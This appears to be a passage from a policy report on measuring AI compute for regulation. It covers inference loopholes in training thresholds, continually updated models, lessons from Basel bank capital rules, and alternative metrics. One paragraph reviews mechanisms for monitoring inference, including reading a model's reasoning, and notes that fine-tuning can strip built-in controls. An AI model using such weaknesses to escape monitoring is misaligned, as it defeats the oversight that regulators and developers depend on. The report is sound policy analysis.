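Ord argues that more inference improves results more efficiently than further reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* summarises his claim that a developer needs roughly 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times more inference. He adds that reinforcement learning mainly helps a model make use of longer outputs, which the developer has to pay for every time someone uses the model. Epoch replies that the data on reinforcement learning is limited, and that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly.

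The compute needed per answer limits a company with millions of customers much more than someone with a few important questions. If a model uses 10^17 operations for an answer with a hundred times the usual reasoning, a billion such answers would take 10^26 operations, the training compute threshold for a frontier model under the state laws. A person designing a weapon might need only a thousand of them, or 10^20 operations, which one H100 at half speed could do in a little over two days.

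Erben and colleagues leave inference out of their proposed threshold because they expect the companies that build on a model, rather than its developer, to adopt these techniques. That reasoning fits a developer that only sells access to a model, but it fits less well when the developer also runs its own chatbot and decides how long the model reasons before it answers.

### Rules for inference

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares how the EU AI Act, the revoked US order of 2023 and an emerging British code of practice treat inference. According to Ansari, all three tie their obligations to training compute, and none attaches a duty to inference. The sample is small, and only the EU Act is both binding and in force. But the finding also holds for South Korea and the three American states, because their thresholds count only training compute.

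Once a model is above the EU threshold, its provider must keep assessing and reducing systemic risks for as long as the model is in use, which would include risks that appear when the model reasons for longer. The Commission also strongly advises providers that contest the systemic-risk presumption to describe the tools they expect the model to use and how much text it can take in at once. Neither the duty nor the advice applies to a model below the threshold, however much inference its users buy, unless the Commission designates it individually.

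Ansari suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers once might take only 10^24 in one that samples repeatedly or reasons for longer. Ansari raises this as a possibility and did not measure it. The hundredfold saving is much larger than the tenfold difference in model size that 48 attempts made up for on GSM8K, a single narrow test. If the saving is real for some dangerous tasks, a model could reach the level of capability that worries the American states with a tenth of the compute that triggers the EU's safety duties.

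To find out what regulators could do about this, Ansari reviewed 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and controlling inference. These include checking the identity of customers who use a model through an API, confirming that a company is running the model it claims to run, and reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. For 15 of the 20, at least one major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially. This count measures whether the technology exists. Ansari assesses separately whether it would hold up as regulation.

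Ansari concludes that the mechanisms are ready only if the company running the model cooperates and its users have low or moderate skill, and that none is adequate against a state that runs the model itself. Anyone who can fine-tune a model can also remove the controls built into it, though controls on the surrounding platform may survive. The ratings are based on evidence from four vendors. A second person independently checked seven of the ratings, agreeing exactly on five and choosing a rating one step more cautious for the other two.

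Inference is also harder to monitor than training because of how people buy it. A training customer is usually a large company that rents thousands of chips for weeks. Inference customers send huge numbers of small requests, many written by software, and one person can spread requests over many accounts. Monitoring each request can also mean reading private conversations, which is much more intrusive than logging a training job. Models with public weights can run on a user's own computer, which Ansari treats as a gap in the ratings' coverage. A regulator could therefore start with the large commercial services, where a few companies already hold the records, but it would still need another approach for open models.

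### Models that keep training

A model's training compute has a final total only if training ends, but some developers now update their models every few weeks. The Commission treats all of a provider's work after a large pre-training run as development of the same model, so the model's compute total can only grow. If a provider pre-trains a model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP and adds 10^24 every three months, the model passes the EU threshold with the fifth update, 15 months after pre-training. The provider would have had no systemic-risk duties when it released the model, and would acquire them without doing another large run.

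A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will exceed the threshold. Under a rolling programme, it is hard to say when the provider learns this, because any steady programme of updates will eventually pass 10^25. Erben and colleagues suggest that the duty should start when a provider commits to a programme that it expects to pass the threshold within a defined period. They don't propose a length for that period, but the choice matters. The provider in the example would have to notify the Commission at release if the period were two years, but not if it were one.

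Developers can also build several products from one base model. If SemiAnalysis is right about GPT-4o, the Commission's approach would seem to make o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series stages of a single model. Suppose a base took 2 × 10^25 FLOP and each of three branches took another 5 × 10^24. Each product then totals 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the family totals 3.5 × 10^25. The guidelines don't explain whether a provider should add up branches that contributed nothing to one another. At these sizes, the provider's EU duties are the same either way. But a family with a base of 8 × 10^25 and three branches of 10^25 each could be above or below the American threshold, depending on whether a state counted the branches together.

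The EU also treats identical updates differently depending on who makes them. If a provider adds 10^24 FLOP to its own model every quarter, all of it counts. If unrelated companies each add 10^24 FLOP to their own copies of a model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, each modification is a sixth of the parent's compute, and none of the companies becomes a provider.

A provider that has persuaded the Commission that its model poses no systemic risk must notify it again if an update substantially changes the facts behind that decision, and the Commission can then reverse itself. In California and New York, Gluck notes, large developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they decide when a model has changed enough to need new disclosures. Each developer therefore chooses when an updated model needs new disclosures, and two developers with the same update schedule could choose differently.

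## What would make compute figures comparable across countries?

Bank regulators have spent nearly four decades trying to make capital ratios comparable across countries. A capital ratio compares a bank's own funds with the risks it has taken. Supervisors from 27 jurisdictions agree on the rules for it in the Basel Committee. In 2012 they began testing whether banks that follow those rules get the same results, and often the banks don't. The tests also measured some of the reasons for the differences, which nobody appears to have done for training compute.

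### How a capital ratio works

A bank funds its loans with deposits, other debt and capital, which is its owners' money and absorbs losses. Its risk-weighted capital ratio is its capital divided by its risk-weighted assets, which are the sum of its assets, each multiplied by a weight for its riskiness. Suppose a bank holds $50 billion of safe bonds with a weight of 20% and $50 billion of company loans with a weight of 100%. Its risk-weighted assets are $10 billion + $50 billion = $60 billion, so $6 billion of capital gives a ratio of 10%.

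Large banks may calculate many of the weights with their own models if their supervisor approves. These models estimate how likely a borrower is to default and how much of the loan the bank would then lose. If this bank's model gave the company loans a weight of 80%, its risk-weighted assets would fall to $50 billion and its ratio would rise to 12%, even though its loans and capital had not changed.

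### Thirty-two banks, the same borrowers

To separate differences in method from differences in lending, supervisors gave 32 banking groups from 13 jurisdictions the same list of governments, banks and large companies to assess. The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) found that for 22 of the 32, the differences in method would move a 10% capital ratio by no more than one percentage point. For the outliers, they would move it by up to two points in either direction, so identical loans and capital could give 8% at one bank and 12% at another. These estimates assume that each bank treats the rest of its lending to such borrowers as it treated the sample.

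The banks mostly agreed on which borrowers were riskier but disagreed about how risky each one was. They disagreed most about governments, which rarely default and so leave little data to learn from.

Banks' average risk weights differed mainly because of what the banks had lent, not how they calculated the weights. Using data on more than 100 banks, the Basel Committee attributed up to three-quarters of the variation to real differences in lending and the rest to the practices of banks and their supervisors.

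Trading portfolios gave similar results. The Basel Committee's *Report on the regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets for market risk* (2013) found that, in a first exercise with 15 banks, about a quarter of the variation came from multipliers that supervisors had applied. Supervisors typically don't disclose these decisions, so an investor comparing two banks could not have corrected for them.

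A second exercise, published in December 2013 and also titled *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013), gave 17 banks 35 ordinary portfolios and seven complex credit portfolios. On the two most diversified portfolios, the standard deviation of the capital requirement was between 24% and 30% of the average. Supervisors then recalculated one of the risk measures for every bank using the same number of years of data, the same method for scaling up short-term losses, and the same method for picking the percentile that counts as a bad outcome. The spread fell by only about a third, and the rest came from differences in the profit-and-loss histories that the banks had calculated for the same positions.

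One type of model varied much less than it had a year earlier. The Basel Committee thinks this may be because banks' practices had converged and supervisors had by then approved every model in the sample. The Committee's *Second report on risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2016) describes a similar exercise that the European Banking Authority ran in parallel, and a study of 35 banks that extended the work to retail and small-business lending.

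### A simple ratio and a floor

The Basel rules contain two remedies for unreliable models. One is the leverage ratio, which ignores risk weights and divides capital by total exposure. The bank in the example has a ratio of 6%, whichever model it uses. But American and international accounting rules treat derivatives differently, which can make one bank look far larger than another with the same contracts, so the committee had to write its own definition of exposure.

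As a side effect, banks need as much capital for $100 of government bonds as for $100 of risky loans. A bank near its limit can therefore earn more by replacing bonds with loans, which is the opposite of what supervisors want. In 2020 the US Federal Reserve temporarily left government bonds and central bank deposits out of its version of the ratio so that banks could keep holding them.

The other remedy is a floor. Under the final rules, a bank must hold at least 72.5% of the capital that the committee's standard method would require. Banks have an incentive to minimise risk weights when their own models set their minimum capital, according to a summary of the reforms from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the committee. American Banker's *Global regulators agree on capital ‘floor’ for remaining Basel rules* presents the floor as a way to make banks comparable across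 jurisdictions.

In the example, the standard method gives risk-weighted assets of $60 billion. If the bank's model gave $36 billion, the floor would raise that to $43.5 billion, and the reported ratio would fall from 16.7% to 13.8%. The ratio under the standard method is 10%, so the floor narrows the difference but doesn't remove it. The floor also makes the ratio less sensitive to risk, because once it applies, a bank that replaces risky loans with ones its model rates as safer may see no improvement in its ratio.

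A floor also has to be calculated in a standard way. In the December 2013 exercise, the floor for complex credit portfolios varied more between banks than the results of any of the models, because banks had also used models to calculate the floor.

Arguments about the level of the floor delayed the whole package by a year, according to Euromoney's *Banks breathe a little sigh of relief as Basel III is completed*. The floor is now in effect in around 80% of member jurisdictions, according to the Basel Committee (2025). But only eight of twenty jurisdictions had fully implemented the whole framework, and the United States and the United Kingdom had yet to finish, according to an official at a discussion summarised in Eurofi's *Divergent global implementation of Basel III* (2025).

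### Which parts fit compute

Training compute resembles a bank's leverage ratio. Both add up units regardless of what each is for, so an operation used to learn virology counts the same as one used to learn poetry. A bank near its leverage limit has a reason to favour risky assets. Similarly, a developer near a compute threshold has a reason to favour distillation, better data or longer reasoning at inference, which can add a lot of capability for few counted operations.

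Compute has an advantage over bank capital because every training run has a true number of operations, even if nobody recorded it. Nobody knows the true probability that a government will default, so two banks can disagree about it indefinitely. The Basel Committee also wants some variety in banks' models, because the financial system could become less stable if all banks modelled risk in the same way. There is no such reason to let developers count operations in different ways.

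A floor would only partly work for training compute. A regulator could let developers use their own methods but reject any total below 72.5% of what a standard formula gives. For Llama 3.1 405B, the usual shortcut formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so the floor would be about 2.75 × 10^25. The regulator would then reject a hardware-based estimate that assumes 20% utilisation, which gives 2.2 × 10^25. But no equally simple formula exists for rollouts or synthetic data, so the floor would mostly prevent undercounting in the part of the total that is already easiest to check.

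### One described run, many totals

The exercise with identical portfolios is the best model for this. Organisers would describe one training run in detail and ask several developers and regulators to calculate its total compute.

Suppose the description covers a dense model with 400 billion parameters, pre-trained on 30 trillion tokens using 60 million H100-hours. Reinforcement learning takes another 20 million H100-hours, and an older model uses 6 × 10^24 operations to generate private synthetic training data. One participant uses the architecture-based shortcut for pre-training, assumes 5% utilisation for reinforcement learning, and leaves out the synthetic data. Another assumes 50% utilisation for every chip-hour and counts the synthetic data. The organisers repeat the exercise three times, adding one shared instruction each time.

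| Instructions so far | Lower total | Higher total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6 × 10^25 | 1.48 × 10^26 | 96% |
| Pre-training ran at 36% utilisation | 7.6 × 10^25 | 1.09 × 10^26 | 44% |
| Reinforcement learning ran at 12% | 8.1 × 10^25 | 9.1 × 10^25 | 14% |
| Synthetic data counts | 8.7 × 10^25 | 9.1 × 10^25 | 6% |

In the second row, the second participant also applies 36% to reinforcement learning because it was given no better figure. In the first two rows, the participants' figures for the same run fall on opposite sides of the American threshold. The last 6% of the gap comes from the difference between the two formulas. The participants' figures converge this neatly because the example is invented and leaves out merged models, discarded weeks and reused components. With real banks, fixing three choices removed only a third of the spread.

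Regulators should take part as well as developers. The European Commission, the state authorities and the South Korean ministry could each calculate a total under their own law. They would then find out whether they interpret "cumulative" in the same way before a real case depended on it. Differences between supervisors explained much of the spread in the first trading exercise, and supervisors may not notice such differences until they work on the same example.

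The exercise would cost little, and because the run is fictional, no developer would have to reveal its chips, data or model size. However, the Basel Committee warns that hypothetical portfolios show potential rather than actual variation. A developer just above a threshold also gains by choosing the lowest defensible figure, while a participant in an exercise does not. The exercise would show how much honest counts differ, and real counts might differ more.

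Compute would also be harder to standardise than bank capital. Banks start from a common rulebook, while the European Commission accepts any method that a provider believes is accurate enough, and the American states don't specify a method. There are also few developers to compare. The Basel Committee could publish a chart of 32 unnamed banks, but if only six developers took part, readers could probably guess which one was the outlier.

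The most serious difference from banking is that training compute has no equivalent of a balance sheet. A bank's loans appear in accounts that an outside auditor has checked, and each borrower has its own record of the debt. When a developer counts its own operations on its own chips, no other party has a matching record. The nearest equivalent would be the complete log of chip-hours that Dean and Larsen propose, which no law requires.

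### Steps towards a common method

The American research centre CSET points out that companies track money using shared rules. Generally accepted accounting principles let a company combine its accounts at several banks in one set of books, and let outsiders compare it with other companies. Compute has no such standard, so a developer that trains with three cloud companies has no agreed way to add up their records.

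In 2024 the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, published guidance on measuring training compute, which is a first draft of a common method. Erben and colleagues describe it as a consensus among several of those developers and use it as the starting point for their own annex. They say it needs additions to cover the EU's idea of cumulative compute and newer training methods. The thresholds regulate the companies behind the guidance, so a regulator would want to examine what it leaves out.

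*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven principles for such a standard, intended to leave little room for gaming, avoid discouraging safety work, and work consistently across companies and jurisdictions. The first two aims can conflict. Excluding safety work from the total gives developers a reason to label other work as safety work, but counting it gives developers near a threshold a reason to do less of it. The European Commission excludes evaluations, a category narrow enough to be fairly safe from relabelling.

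A standard would also have to settle the unit. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares American and international rules, the Washington think tank CSIS explains FLOPs as operations per second. Eichen makes the same mistake about the Korean decree. If 10^26 were a speed, reaching it would take a cluster of roughly 100 billion H100s.

The formal standards bodies do not appear to have published a method for counting training compute, and have worked mainly on other subjects. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI, and the European bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards for high-risk systems under the AI Act.

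The international network of AI safety institutes, which nine countries and the EU launched in November 2024, could organise the exercise described above, but so far it has concentrated on testing models. Its American member, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has testing agreements with five large developers but administers no compute threshold. The US states that do have thresholds are not members.

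The EU and the United States have no agreement to accept each other's compute figures or classifications. Their 1998 mutual recognition agreement covers products such as telecoms equipment, so it offers only a legal model. Recognising each other's duties would be easier than recognising each other's thresholds. CSIS finds that American state bills and international rules increasingly include the same four requirements: a safety framework, its publication, a risk assessment and measures to reduce the risks. They differ on which models and developers to cover. A regulator could therefore accept a safety framework written for another jurisdiction while still deciding for itself who needs one.

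Scientists could settle some of the technical questions. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, argues that there is no established process for reaching scientific agreement on AI policy and that NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, should start one. His model is the UN's climate panel, whose authors discuss disagreements repeatedly instead of voting, and record dissent. Such a process might settle how much compute a rollout takes, but lawmakers would still have to decide whether the rollout should count.

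Countries could also compare figures without first agreeing on a definition. The Basel Committee responded to its results partly by seeking better disclosure, so that readers could understand the remaining variation. The equivalent for compute would be a common form with a separate row for pre-training, parameter updates in reinforcement learning, rollouts, private synthetic data and reused components. Each regulator would add up the rows that its own law counts. In the example above, an official could see that the two participants disagreed about synthetic data. But a breakdown reveals much more about a developer's methods than a total does, so companies would resist publishing it.

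### Other measures on the same four tests

Lawmakers already combine compute with other measures or are considering it. The table applies the tests from the opening section to each of them.

| Measure | Same definition | Same calculation | Checkable by others | Related to the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Partly | Usually within a factor of two | Hard without the developer's records | Loosely |
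| Developer's revenue | Mostly | Mostly | Yes, from audited accounts | Barely |
| AI research spending | Partly | Differs between accounting systems | Partly | Loosely |
| Cost of training | No | Depends on assumed prices | Partly, from invoices | No better than compute |
| Capability tests | Only if everyone uses the same test | Sensitive to how testers run it | Yes, with access to the model | Most directly |
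| Number of users | No | Varies | From the company's logs; impossible for many open models | For some risks |

Revenue does best on the first three tests because accountants have already standardised it, but lawmakers still have to choose which revenue to count. The American states count all of a company's revenue, including that of its affiliates, while Anthropic's proposed federal framework counts only AI revenue. A conglomerate could be above $500 million under one rule and far below it under the other. A regulator can't learn anything about a particular model from either figure.

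Research spending is closer to what regulators care about, but accounting rules for it differ between countries. American rules generally require companies to record research and development as a cost in the year they spend the money. The international standards that European companies use require them to record some development spending as an asset and spread its cost over later years. Two companies with identical projects could therefore report different annual totals. Each would also have to decide how much of its spending was on AI.

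A threshold on training cost would be little more than a compute threshold expressed in money. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million, and another that operations get about 1.35 times cheaper each year. A limit fixed at $7 million would therefore correspond to about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP three years later. The $7 million figure is also uncertain. At the rental price of $2 per H100-hour assumed earlier, the same run costs about $11 million, and both estimates leave open whether to count staff or failed experiments.

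**Capability tests** measure what a model can do, which is what a law about dangerous models is meant to address, but they can be run only after a developer has trained the model. Erben and colleagues add that scores change with the wording of a question and how testers let the model reason. A low score may also mean only that the testers failed to elicit an ability the model has. Erben and colleagues suggest fixed rules for prompting and a single score that combines results from varied benchmarks.

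The AI Futures Project similarly wants the US government to track frontier models with one metric, such as Epoch's index of general capability, and to include private tests that developers can't train for. Other governments can't run a private test, so it has the same drawback for international comparison as the classified cyber benchmark under Executive Order 14409.

Something like the Basel exercise already exists for capability tests. In 2024 the network of safety institutes had several members test the same model, Llama 3.1 405B, to see how far their methods agreed. Governments have therefore done more to make these tests comparable than to do the same for compute figures, although the tests are harder to standardise.

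User counts, like compute figures, depend on how they are defined. The AI Act refers to registered business users, while the EU's law on online platforms uses average monthly users. Zalando, a German clothing retailer, challenged the European Commission's count of its users under that law in court and lost in 2025. A count for an AI model would also have to include people who use it through another company's product, whom the developer may not know about.

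The AI Futures Project's preferred long-term rule would skip these measures and limit risk directly, with outside assessors estimating how much danger each company creates. This approach fits the law's aim most closely but is probably the hardest to reproduce, since two assessors' estimates could differ far more than two banks' figures. The AI Futures Project concedes that the rule's subjectivity makes it more vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government.

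How a law combines its measures matters as much as which measures it uses. In the American states, a mistake in either the compute or the revenue figure can free a large developer from most duties, whereas the EU can still classify a model by its test results or reach if the compute figure is wrong. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that lawmakers also keep the power to replace a metric.
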